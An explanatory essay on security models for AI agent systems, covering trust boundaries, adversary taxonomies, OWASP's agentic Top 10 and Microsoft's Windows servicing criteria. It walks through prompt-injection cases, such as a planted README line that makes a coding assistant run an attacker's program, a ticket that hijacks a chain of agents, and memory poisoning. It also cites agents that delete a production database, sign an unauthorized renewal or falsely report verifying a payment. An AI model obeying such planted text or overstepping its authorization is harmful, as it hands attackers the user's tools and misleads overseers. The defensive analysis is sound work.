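# Security models for AI agent systems: trust boundaries, threat taxonomies and statements of what a control does not guarantee

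## What a security model for an AI agent states

A security model describes what a system protects, from whom, by what means, and what stays unprotected when those means work as designed. Engineers wrote security models for operating systems, smart cards and firewalls long before language models existed. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Like those earlier systems, it needs a security model because people give it access to things they value, and other people would like to misuse that access. Agents are unusual in that anyone who can put text in front of the model has some chance of steering it.

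### The agent loop and its single channel

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls the harness, assembles a context from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents the agent has fetched. The model produces text from this context. If the text has the form of a tool call, such as a request to open a web page or run a command, software outside the model executes the request and appends the result to the context, and the model runs again. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a systematization of attacks on agents, describes the cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating state. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

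The model never executes anything itself. It acts only through ordinary software, which could in principle block its actions. The problem is that the results of tool calls return as text to the same context that holds the instructions.

Dehghantanha gives the example of a developer who asks a coding assistant to find trending Python projects and set one up locally. The assistant has web access and a tool for running shell commands. It browses a list, picks a project, copies it to the developer's machine and runs the setup. An attacker has added a line to the project's README file telling the AI to download and execute a program from the attacker's site. The line enters the context with the rest of the README, the model includes it in its plan, and the shell tool runs it. No component has malfunctioned in the usual sense. This is prompt injection, in which a model receives text as data but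 follows it as an instruction. It is indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent and only leaves text where the agent will find it.

Some older systems also mixed commands with data and were later fixed. Telephone switches once took control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, and people learned to issue commands by whistling. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how the telephone network solved this with Signaling System 7, which moved control commands to a separate channel and became a standard in the 1980s. He considers SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in what should be plain data, the same kind of problem. Parameterised queries prevent it because the database engine cannot interpret the user's input as a command, whatever it contains.

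A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the model only predicts the next token from the text it is given. Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, mark the data as data, or scan for attacks. David C thinks some of this is worth doing, but these measures impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. This is a hedged judgement about current models, not a proof.

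David C instead compares prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged party tricks a privileged component into making a request on its behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends assuming that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct use of the agent's tools. For the coding assistant, that would be as bad as letting a stranger type into the developer's shell. His argument concerns the language model itself, however. Software outside it can still block the command, and most of the firm guarantees in a security model depend on that software.

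### The basic terms

An asset is something whose secrecy, integrity or availability its owner wants to keep. The coding assistant's assets include the developer's source code, the login keys on the same machine and the assistant's authority to act. The README's author may have no interest in the code and want only to run commands on the machine. The adversary is a party whom the analyst assumes to be trying to cause harm, here the README's author. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, defines a threat as an adverse action by a threat agent on an asset. A concern that lacks the action, the agent or the asset isn't yet a threat in this sense. For example, "prompt injection" alone is not a threat because it is a technique with no specified asset or attacker.

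A trust boundary is where data, control or authority passes between parts of a system that its designers trust to different degrees. README text crosses one when it enters the context, and the model's proposed command crosses another on its way to the shell. A control is a measure that prevents, reduces or detects a threat. If the developer runs the shell tool inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and a restricted network connection, the container is a control at the second boundary.

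The container protects the login keys only if the container software, the operating system beneath it and the settings that control which folders are visible inside all work. Those parts form the trusted computing base for this protection, meaning everything that must work correctly for it to hold. An assumption is a condition that whoever writes the security model accepts as true without checking, for example that nobody will loosen the container's settings next month to fix a failing build.

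Residual risk is the risk that remains when all the controls work as designed. The hostile command may still wreck the project's own files, because the container has to let the assistant write to them. OpenAI's guide uses a similar term, "effective blast radius", for the harm still possible after controls are enforced. In its example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person's approval before anything goes out limits what the agent can send, but doesn't address the sensitive records it has already read or the other permitted paths through which they could leak.

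Common Criteria distinguishes between correct and sufficient controls. Controls are correct if they do what their makers claim, and sufficient if doing so would counter the threats. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is on the permitted list and the amount is under the limit, so the renewal rightly passes every check. The controls are correct but insufficient, because the company still ends up with a contract that nobody authorized the agent to sign.

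### Describing the adversary

The term "attacker" is too broad to be useful in a security model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, April 2026), which covers 116 papers, describes adversaries along four dimensions.

- Position is where the adversary stands. An external one has no access to the system and can only plant content where the agent may find it; a semi-trusted one is a legitimate user with bounded access; a supply-chain adversary can compromise the models, tools or frameworks out of which others build the agent.
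- Knowledge runs from black-box (the adversary sees only inputs and outputs) through gray-box (knows the architecture but not the model's weights) to white-box (full access).
- Goal is to extract private data, to alter the agent's behaviour, or to disrupt its operation.
- Persistence separates a single attempt from a campaign over many sessions.

The README's author is external, probably black-box, and wants to alter behaviour. Whether the attack is one-shot depends on the agent. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, the planted line might tell it to record a "project convention" which does its damage three weeks later. Chu points out why this is hard to catch: the planting looks like a normal write to memory, the harm begins with a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that span sessions. A product that did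 well on them has therefore shown something about one-shot adversaries and very little about patient ones. (One person did the survey's classification, so its exact counts deserve some slack, though this finding doesn't hang on them.)

The four dimensions don't cover every adversary. Dehghantanha lists five classes: the unprivileged outsider who sends prompts, the provider of malicious content, the supply-chain attacker, the insider or developer, and the compromised outside service the agent relies on. The insider doesn't fit neatly into any of Chu's three positions, although a separate table in the survey includes the developer and the operator among six kinds of actor who might betray the system. A hijacked mail provider is also hard to place, because its messages arrive through a legitimate channel. It seems safest to use the four dimensions as a checklist, then write down in plain words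 who the adversary is and what they can access.

Designers intend agents to give precedence to instructions from the developer, then the operator (the organization deploying the agent), then the user, and last the environment, which includes web pages and tool results. In practice, most agents treat content from the environment as authoritative, as happens in the README case. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces every attack on tool use in the survey to it.

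### A reference architecture

In Dehghantanha's reference design, a user supplies a goal, an optional planner breaks it into steps, and the model, or an orchestrating program around it, picks the next action. The tools include a web browser, a shell or code runner (ideally in a sandbox), files and databases, outside services such as mail and payments, and a channel to other agents. Memory carries history and intermediate results from step to step. Many systems also have a retriever, which searches an indexed collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the context.

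Two trust boundaries matter most in this security model. The first is around the context, where web pages, uploaded files and emails come in. Dehghantanha says to treat all such content as hostile. The second is between the AI model's output and anything that executes it. The AI model is treated there as an untrusted code generator, and software must validate its output before running it.

The paper then lists the trusted computing base, which includes the machinery that executes tools, the store of secrets, the indexing pipeline for private documents and, surprisingly, the model's weights and the system prompt. This seems to conflict with treating the model as an untrusted generator. The two can be roughly reconciled by requiring that nobody has tampered with the weights and that the output is still checked. But I think the conflict mostly disappears if the trusted base is defined separately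 for each claim. Common Criteria takes this approach, defining its counterpart to the trusted computing base as whatever hardware and software a product relies on to enforce its *stated requirements*. The model is therefore in the base for the claim "the assistant ignores instructions in README files", but not for the claim "the shell tool cannot read the login keys", which can hold even if someone manipulates the model.

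Dehghantanha also proposes a measure of how far an attacker has to travel. Draw the system as a graph whose nodes are stages of the pipeline and whose arrows are permitted influences. With *U* the set of untrusted inputs and *Π* the set of privileged actions, the privilege-escalation distance is the length of the shortest path between them:

PED = min dist(u, π), over all u in U and π in Π.

For the coding assistant, the path has three steps: from README to context, from context to proposed command, and from proposed command to execution. Requiring the developer to approve each command would add a fourth. Counting steps helps find short paths that nobody had noticed, but it is a poor measure of safety. By default every step counts equally, so an approval box that a tired developer clicks without reading adds as much to the count as a firewall.

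A control's position in the system also limits which attacks it can detect. Chu states this as a proposition about an agent divided into layers, each with its own kind of attack material (token sequences, stored memories, tool results, software packages and so on), with no overlap between the kinds. If a control inspects only one layer's material and an attack puts its payload only in another's, the control raises an alarm no more often than it would without the attack, because its input is the same in both cases. This follows almost immediately from the premises, but the premises are doubtful. README text is a tool result and then also a sequence of tokens in the context, and Chu also writes that dangerous attacks often cross layers. The survey's headline claim, that a control at one layer has "zero detection power" against attacks at another, is therefore stronger than the proposition supports.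 The narrower claim is still useful, because a filter that inspects web pages won't detect an instruction that arrives inside a software package, and anyone who advertises the filter should say which layer it inspects.

### Two older practices

The habit of drawing the system first comes from Microsoft's approach to threat modelling. *Threat modeling from the front lines* (Microsoft, 2012) has engineers identify the processes, data stores, data flows and external entities, then go through them with the mnemonic STRIDE. Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder developed the mnemonic at Microsoft, according to the encyclopedia entry *STRIDE model*. It covers six threats, each of which Microsoft pairs with the property it violates: spoofing, or posing as someone or something else (authentication); tampering, or changing something without authorization (integrity); repudiation, or disavowing an action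 (non-repudiation); information disclosure (confidentiality); denial of service (availability); and elevation of privilege (authorization). OpenAI still recommends STRIDE for agents in 2026, among other frameworks, though it fits them a little loosely because one attack can fall into several categories. The README attack is spoofing because a stranger's text passes for an instruction, tampering because it changes the agent's plan, and elevation of privilege because someone who could only edit a web page now runs commands as the developer. Listing the attack under all three does no harm. A larger gap is that STRIDE produces a list of things that could go wrong without stating which of them the product prevents.

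Common Criteria uses a document called a security target, written for one particular product. (The current edition of the standard's first part is ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).) The document begins with a security problem definition, which lists separately the threats, the organization's own rules, and the assumptions about the environment in which the product will run. It then sets out objectives that the product must meet, whose correctness the evaluators examine, and objectives that its surroundings must meet, which the evaluators take for granted. The author has to show that the two groups together counter the threats. Evaluators don't test assumptions, so the standard allows them only about the environment, never about the product's own behaviour. If the model is part of an agent product, the product's maker may not assume that the model ignores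 hostile READMEs; the evaluators have to test that claim. The maker could avoid this by declaring the model somebody else's service and hence part of the environment. The standard gives evaluators a role in detecting unrealistic assumptions, but it leaves the writing of the problem definition outside the evaluation and includes a warning that the usefulness of the result depends strongly on how well that definition is written.

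### The five parts of a claim

Few agent developers will commission a formal evaluation, but the core of the security target can be reduced to five things a reader needs to check a claim of protection: the property that is supposed to hold, the adversary against whom it holds, the point where it is enforced, the assumptions it rests on, and the exclusions, meaning the harms, adversaries and paths the claim doesn't cover.

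The claim that the coding assistant "protects against prompt injection" outlines a property but omits the other four parts. The table compares it with a testable claim.

| Part | "Protects against prompt injection" | A checkable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Injection does not succeed, in some unstated sense | No command run through the shell tool can read the developer's files outside the project folder, or connect to any host except the code-hosting site and the package index |
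| Adversary | Missing | Anyone who can publish text or code in a public repository, knows the design and can try as often as they like |
| Enforcing point | Missing | The container in which the shell tool runs, and its firewall |
| Assumptions | Missing | The container software and operating system have no flaw this adversary can exploit; nobody has loosened the settings |
| Exclusions | Missing | Damage to the project folder and theft of secrets kept in it; data that leaves through the two permitted hosts or the browsing tool; code the developer later runs outside the container |

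Even the one part that the short sentence supplies is ambiguous. It could mean that the model disregards the planted line, or that the model obeys it and nothing bad follows. These describe different products, and testing one does not test the other. The right-hand claim removes the ambiguity by stating that the login keys outside the project folder stay where they are even if the model does everything the README asks.

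The right-hand claim is also narrower than most buyers would like, and the exclusions show where. The browsing tool's requests don't pass through the container's firewall, so a model that has read the project's source code could leak pieces of it by putting them into a web address and opening that address. OpenAI warns about this combination of access to sensitive data and a way to send data out. The exclusion gives developers a reason to switch the browsing tool off for private code, which they would not get from "protects against prompt injection" alone. David C advises buyers to beware of any product claiming to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer makers who understand how their product reduces it.

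The enforcing point also determines what kind of guarantee a control can provide. A deterministic control, such as the firewall in the table, applies a fixed rule and gives the same decision for the same request. A probabilistic control, usually a trained model, decides correctly only at some measured rate.

If the coding assistant relied instead on a classifier that scans README files for suspicious instructions, the property in the table would have to include a failure rate and the attacks used to measure it. OpenAI would let such a classifier flag doubtful cases and recommend human review, but never serve as the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

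## OWASP's lists of agent threats and what a mapping to them shows

A maker who doesn't write out all five parts of a claim can instead publish a coverage mapping, a table that matches a product's controls to the entries in a threat taxonomy (a numbered list of kinds of threat). For agents, the list often comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation known for its top-ten lists of software risks. Microsoft publishes such a mapping for its Agent Governance Toolkit. Readers need to know how OWASP compiled the list and what kind of thing each entry names before they can judge how much a filled cell shows.

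### Three lists

OWASP's GenAI Security Project began publishing on agents in February 2025 with *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, a catalogue whose threats now run from T1 to T17. In December 2025 it added the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries ASI01 to ASI10, named after the Agentic Security Initiative, the working group responsible. Sotiropoulos (2026), the group's co-lead, describes the shorter list in *Agentic Security* as a compass built on top of the existing work. The group updated the catalogue to version 1.1 at the same time to keep the two consistent.

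The Top 10 for LLM Applications is an older series about software that contains a language model, whether or not the model can act. Its current edition dates from August 2026. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads, who limit the list to the model as a component inside an application. They say the risk belongs on the agentic list once the model has tools to call, memory between sessions and downstream consequences.

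OWASP's LLM and agentic lists overlap. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order of the LLM list as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, the supply chain, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption (of computing resources and money) and misinformation. The last three are exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vector search, and poor handling of the model's output. Excessive agency means damage that follows from giving a model too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. A model without tools has little agency, so by the leads' own rule most of this entry belongs on the agentic list, where much of it reappears as ASI02 and ASI03. OWASP maps the two lists to each other (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), but a maker who restricts an agent to four permitted tools can still count that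 one control under an entry in each list.

### The ten agentic entries

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario that launched the list, gives an incident or a demonstrated exploit for six of the ten entries. For the other four, the table below uses illustrative scenarios from Sotiropoulos's slides. MCP in the table stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to discover and call outside tools.

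| Entry | Mechanism | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text planted in an email, document or tool result replaces the agent's goal | EchoLeak, in which one email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or reuses credentials intended for another task or agent | Scenario: a powerful GitHub token leaks from a developer's assistant to a less privileged agent |
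| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a tool, prompt or other agent that an attacker has altered or impersonated | The GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs code at an attacker's suggestion | AutoGPT, which ran commands it had read on a web page |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content enters the agent's memory or document index and steers later work | The Gemini memory attack |
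| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without checking the sender or the content | Scenario: an attacker registers a fake agent under a copied description |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One wrong output passes from agent to agent and does more harm at each step | Scenario: a false alarm leads defensive agents to shut down a healthy network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | Scenario: an assistant reports that it has verified a fraudulent payment |
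| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent pursues ends that nobody gave it | Replit, whose coding agent deleted a production database |

The entries' numbers are a safer reference than their names because the names vary. In its launch press release, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) called the first entry Agent Behavior Hijacking. Sotiropoulos's slides from the following month use both "Memory & Context Injection" and "Memory & Context Poisoning" for ASI06.

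It matters more when people give the same entry different meanings. For Sotiropoulos, a rogue agent (ASI10) is one that has become misaligned or compromised and acts on its own. The security architect Christian Schneider, in *Every Component Passed Review*, a conference talk about attacks on agents, explains ASI10 as "Agents nobody sanctioned but everyone relies on". A scanner that finds unregistered agents on a company's network would cover ASI10 as Schneider defines it, but it would not have helped with the Replit agent, because the owners already knew that agent was there.

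### How OWASP chose and ranked the entries

The agentic list is based on expert judgement. The OWASP GenAI Security Project reports more than a year of work, over 100 contributors ("hundreds" in the launch post), and an expert board with members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Other reviewers came from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Cisco, which sell agents or security products. Sotiropoulos also describes a public consultation that included banks, Airbus and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

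Neither the launch post nor the press release gives a rule for choosing or ordering the ten entries. Readers can reasonably conclude that many informed people thought these threats worth listing, but they can't infer from the numbering that ASI03 is more common or more damaging than ASI07.

For the 2026 LLM list, OWASP combined experts' votes with a record of incidents. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, described the method to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to read them. Of these, 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail to sort. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The leads defended this split to Help Net Security by saying that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. The incidents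 could still move an entry up or down a tier where they diverged sharply from the votes. Misinformation, which voters had put near the bottom, rose from ninth place to seventh because it ranked near the top in the incident record.

Prompt injection diverged in the other direction. It finished first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. The published weights don't fully explain this result. If OWASP had used them to average each entry's ranks, prompt injection, which came first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, would have averaged at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. An entry that came second in both would have averaged 2 and beaten it. Sensitive information disclosure seems close to that case, since its vote and incident results were close. OWASP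 therefore probably combined scores rather than ranks, so that a big enough lead in the vote could make up for a poor incident result.

OWASP attributes the low incident count to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count could also be low because of how incidents are recorded. Vulnerability databases record flaws in particular products, and if a planted instruction leads to a data leak, whoever reports the case may describe only the leak. A classifier would then count it as sensitive information disclosure. OWASP's explanation is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's own view, reported by ReversingLabs, that prompt injection is now unavoidable and that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them. If injections routinely get through, some other control must be keeping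 them from becoming public incidents, or people aren't recording them as injections.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026, catalogues known vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and breach reports, whereas the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats. Help Net Security covered it under the headline *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. That headline is very different from the August ranking, but the two aren't strictly inconsistent, since the headline concerns agents and the ranking covers a wider class of software. They may also differ in whether they classify incidents by cause or by effect, and OWASP's categories allow either.

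### One attack under several entries

This is possible because the categories are of different kinds. OWASP acknowledges this for its LLM list, whose 2026 edition arranges the entries in three rings, according to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a French-language account. The outer ring contains the ways in: prompt injection, the supply chain, and poisoned data or models. The middle ring contains the conditions that carry an attack further: exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vector search, poor output handling and excessive agency. The centre contains the harms: disclosure of sensitive information, runaway consumption of resources, and misinformation. An attack that moves from the outer ring to the centre therefore involves at least two entries and usually three.

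The agentic list mixes its categories similarly, though its launch post presents the ten entries side by side, without rings. ASI04 is a way in. ASI01, ASI02, ASI03 and ASI05 describe what goes wrong once an attacker is in, and ASI08 describes how the damage spreads. ASI06 is partly a way in and partly a way to stay in. Another analyst might sort some of these differently, and the numbering doesn't show which sorting is right.

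The examples overlap even more than the definitions. In Sotiropoulos's slides, the cases for ASI01, ASI02, ASI04, ASI05 and ASI06 all begin with the agent reading something an attacker wrote and acting on it. The text comes from an email, a crafted request, a tool's output, a web page or a passage intended for long-term memory. The AutoGPT case is nearly the same attack as the hostile README from the previous section. OWASP files it under ASI05 because commands ran, but it would fit just as well under ASI01 because the web page changed the agent's goal.

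Schneider describes a longer case in which a company runs four customer-service agents. A triage agent talks to customers, a knowledge agent looks things up, a transaction agent can change accounts and move money, and a supervisor agent handles approvals and audit logs. A customer submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions. The triage agent passes the instructions along as context, and the transaction agent trusts the triage agent and changes an account. The supervisor logs a normal exchange because every message followed the protocol.

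Schneider draws this as an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps it requires and shows alternatives where more than one step would work. He finds six ASI entries in the whole tree, including its alternatives and optional branches: the hidden instruction (ASI01), instructions stored in the customer's saved preferences (ASI06), the forwarded context (ASI07), confusion over whose authority the transaction agent is using (ASI03), a tired human approver (ASI09), and spreading damage (ASI08). Only three of these (ASI01, ASI07 and ASI03) are needed if the instruction is in the ticket itself, no human approver is involved, and the damage stops at one account.

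The number of entries a product covers is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks it stops. Blocking one step the attacker needs, such as the transaction agent's ability to change accounts at another agent's request, defeats this attack even if every other cell in the table is empty. Controls in five cells may achieve less if the attacker has an alternative to each step they act on. Schneider advises looking for the control that blocks the most attack paths for the least effort. His example is a list of permitted network destinations, which would help against data theft in several of his scenarios.

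### What other taxonomies classify

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base that sorts attacks on AI systems by what the attacker does. It groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting access or taking data out. MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, sorts threats by where in the system they occur. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the foundation model up to the ecosystem where agents interact, and the analyst looks for threats within and between layers. For the hostile README, an analyst using ATLAS would list the attacker's moves, and one using MAESTRO would mark the layers those moves touched.

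A single scheme of either kind leaves something out, according to Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies from September 2026. An attack may enter across one trust boundary, corrupt the agent's state somewhere else and do its harm in a third place, so a list with a single dimension can hide the path. They describe each threat with four sets of labels, which they write as

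T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩.

S is the set of surfaces an attack affects, such as reasoning, memory or tools. B contains the boundaries through which the attack enters or spreads, P contains the security properties it violates, and A contains the architectures in which researchers have tested it. Each set can hold several labels. The README attack would have reasoning and tool execution under S, the boundary between the agent and outside content under B, integrity and authorization under P, and a single agent under A.

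This notation comes closer to a security claim than an ASI number does, because P names a property and B suggests where a control might go. It still omits the assumptions and exclusions. The four sets are also unordered, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge, so the notation doesn't show which step came first. Schneider's trees show the path better.

The label for architectures is perhaps the most useful addition, because it separates threats that people have described from those they have tested. Among 22 studies that released code, prompts or data, Baek and colleagues found that most of the evidence concerned attacks through prompts, memory and tools, usually against single agents. There was much less on attacks that exploit people's trust in agents or spread through complex groups of agents. These are roughly the subjects of ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09, for which OWASP's launch post names no incident.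 The 22 studies are a selection, and Baek and colleagues caution against treating gaps in it as gaps in all research. Still, the studies and OWASP's incidents are quite different kinds of evidence, and both offer little on these threats. A maker who claims to cover those three entries will have had less to test against, so a buyer has reason to ask what the maker did instead.

### What the lists are good for

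When the agentic list launched, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the agent-security company Zenity and one of the reviewers, valued it as a "shared language of the major risks". That language is useful even though it is imprecise. A tester who reports "ASI06 through the notes file" tells the developer where to start reading, and OWASP's longer catalogue lists countermeasures for that threat. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, documents from Microsoft and NVIDIA already refer to OWASP's work on agents.

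The lists also help people notice threats they'd otherwise forget. The developers of the coding assistant will surely think of hostile web pages. Reading the ten entries, they may also think of the notes the assistant keeps between sessions (ASI06), the packages a project's setup script installs (ASI04), and the developer who has clicked "approve" forty times in an afternoon (ASI09). Supply chains are easy to overlook because nothing in the agent's own design looks wrong. A filter for hostile prompts would not have helped in March 2026, when a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models, was available for three hours. Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time.

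Overlap between entries does little harm when developers use the list to find threats. It may even help, since three entries that lead to the same weak point give a developer three chances to find it. The overlap becomes a problem when someone uses a list designed for finding threats to report protection.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agrees in principle with the LLM list's central advice, which is to assume the model will be fooled and to contain the damage, but expects the industry to respond by adding more gates, approval steps and policy engines. He thinks nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because an agent produces new behaviour each time it runs, so he would focus on detecting failures quickly and correcting them. By contrast, Dave Hayes, of the identity company FusionAuth, argues that permissions control what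 a fooled model may do, and that permissions can be deterministic even though the model isn't.

Hayes seems right about harms that a fixed rule can describe. A credential that opens one customer record can't open the whole database, even if the agent behaves in a new way. Maccherone's objection is stronger where the harmful action looks like a permitted one, as with the transaction agent above. He is surely right on the narrower point about lists, because someone who sees ten empty cells in a table tends to buy something for each.

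### Reading one cell

Suppose the maker of the coding assistant publishes a coverage table with a tick against ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution, and the note "shell tool runs in a container". The tick could mean that the container prevents the threat, which would be false because the assistant's job is to run code, and it will run the attacker's code too. It could mean that the container reduces the harm, which is true for files outside the project folder. It could mean that the product detects the threat, which is true if it keeps a log of commands and somebody reads it. Or it could mean only that containers are relevant to code execution, which is true of every container, including one with access to the whole disk.

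OWASP's example shows why the difference matters. AutoGPT ran the commands from the hostile web page inside a Docker container. According to Sotiropoulos, the commands then exploited errors in the container's configuration, escaped and ran on the host machine. A coverage table for AutoGPT could therefore have had the same tick and note.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* separates preventive measures from weaker ones. It recommends that downstream systems check every request against policy, so that the model doesn't decide what is allowed. It then lists further measures that it warns "will not prevent Excessive Agency". A product with strict checks in its database and a product with only one of the further measures can both claim to follow this advice, so a mapping that only ticks the entry would not distinguish them.

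Even "reduces" can mean either making a successful attack less likely or limiting its damage. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every measure against prompt injection lowers its probability without reaching zero. In the same article, Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database company Liquibase, said that every mitigation on the list limits the damage after an injection succeeds. Soroko's description fits a classifier that scans incoming text, and Pickerill's fits a container. A buyer whose agent holds one irreplaceable secret would want to know which kind the product has, because a lower chance of losing the secret helps, but a limit on damage only helps if it covers the secret.

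A tick also doesn't show how well the control works. Schneider recommends assigning each probabilistic control a bypass rate. In his example, a classifier blocks about 85% of injections and a guardrail on the agent's goals blocks about 70%, though these are sample figures and he cites no test for them. If the two controls failed independently, 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of attempts would get past both. They probably don't, since wording that gets past one may well get past the other, and the true figure could be as high as 15%. A coverage table would show the same tick for the pair at either figure, and for the classifier alone.

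A cell can also become false without anyone editing it. Schneider describes a tool whose description is harmless when the developer approves it but changes a week later to include instructions to read the project's secret files. A maker who had reviewed the original description and ticked ASI04 would have been right at the time. Unless the product pins the approved description and requires new approval for any change, the tick records only a past inspection, not continuing protection.

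Most of this would fit into a slightly longer table cell. The cell for the container might read: "Reduces harm. Commands run by the shell tool cannot read files outside the project folder, as long as nobody has loosened the container's default settings. Does not protect files inside the folder." A buyer could test these claims.

Even a mapping with better cells would miss threats that the list leaves out. None of the ten agentic entries covers runaway cost, although unbounded consumption is sixth on the LLM list. The closest entry, ASI08, concerns faults that spread from one agent to another. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, and that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget with no attacker involved. The agentic list also has no entry for being unable to establish afterwards who did what, which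 STRIDE covers as repudiation. Sotiropoulos's general advice includes logging everything and where it came from, but a maker could tick all ten cells and still be unable to tell whether the user or the agent had sent a particular email.

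## Windows: which separations Microsoft commits to repair

A coverage table also doesn't show what the maker will do when somebody gets past a control. Microsoft sets this out in its Security Servicing Criteria for Windows, which its Security Response Center uses to decide which reported vulnerabilities will be serviced, meaning that Microsoft will issue a security update or guidance. After circulating a draft in June 2018, Microsoft (2018) explained that it wanted researchers and customers to know in advance which reports it would act on. Microsoft's first promise about agents depends on these criteria, although the current text doesn't mention agents because it dates from October 2024, a year before Microsoft previewed agent accounts in Windows.

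### Boundaries, features and defence in depth

Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. In practice this is narrower than a trust boundary, since nobody has promised to keep README text out of a coding assistant's context. Microsoft lists ten security boundaries in Windows and intends to repair breaches of all of them. Three matter most for agents:

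- The user boundary stops one user from reading or altering another user's code and data without authorization.
- The session boundary does the same for logon sessions, so that a program running under one sign-in can't interfere with another.
- The AppContainer boundary confines a process to a sandbox, which it can leave only as far as the sandbox's "capabilities" (its listed permissions) allow.

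A security feature builds on these boundaries to counter a specific threat. Microsoft commits to repairing a feature when it expects no design limitation to stop the feature from countering that threat. For example, BitLocker prevents access to encrypted data on a disk while the device is off, and Secure Boot lets only authorized code run before the operating system loads.

A defence-in-depth feature helps against a threat, but its design may leave ways around it. Microsoft's list of these features includes User Account Control, which prompts for an administrator's consent before a system-wide change, and address space layout randomization, which makes the location of a program's memory hard to predict. By default, Microsoft does not issue a security update for a bypass of either.

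Microsoft intends to fix bypasses of Windows Defender Application Control but not of AppLocker, although their stated goals are almost the same. AppLocker is meant to prevent unauthorized applications from executing, and Application Control is meant to let only code that conforms to the device's policy run. A customer couldn't tell from these descriptions alone which class each product belongs to. Even for Application Control, Microsoft excludes bypasses that use a permitted application or require administrative rights.

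Microsoft also lists separations that people commonly mistake for boundaries, including the one between an administrator and the main Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows Server Containers, which share a kernel, are also on the list. Microsoft advises customers whose tenants may attack one another to use Hyper-V isolated containers, which its virtual machine boundary covers. The list is deliberately incomplete, because components "are not considered boundaries unless explicitly named as such".

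### The two questions

Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance for a reported vulnerability if the vulnerability violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. If either condition is not met, Microsoft considers a fix for the next version of Windows but by default issues neither for the current one.

Suppose a researcher finds that a program run by one standard user can read another user's private files. This violates the user boundary, so the case passes to the second question. Another researcher finds a way to make system-wide changes without triggering the User Account Control prompt. Here the answer to the first question is no, so by default Microsoft issues no update, however serious the consequences. It also pays no bounty for that bypass, although it pays for bypasses of many other defence-in-depth features.

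Microsoft's severity ratings for servers can differ for two flaws in the same product. Microsoft rates a flaw that lets a virtual machine run code on its host above "Important". It rates a denial of service "Moderate" if the attacker has to keep connections open to sustain it.

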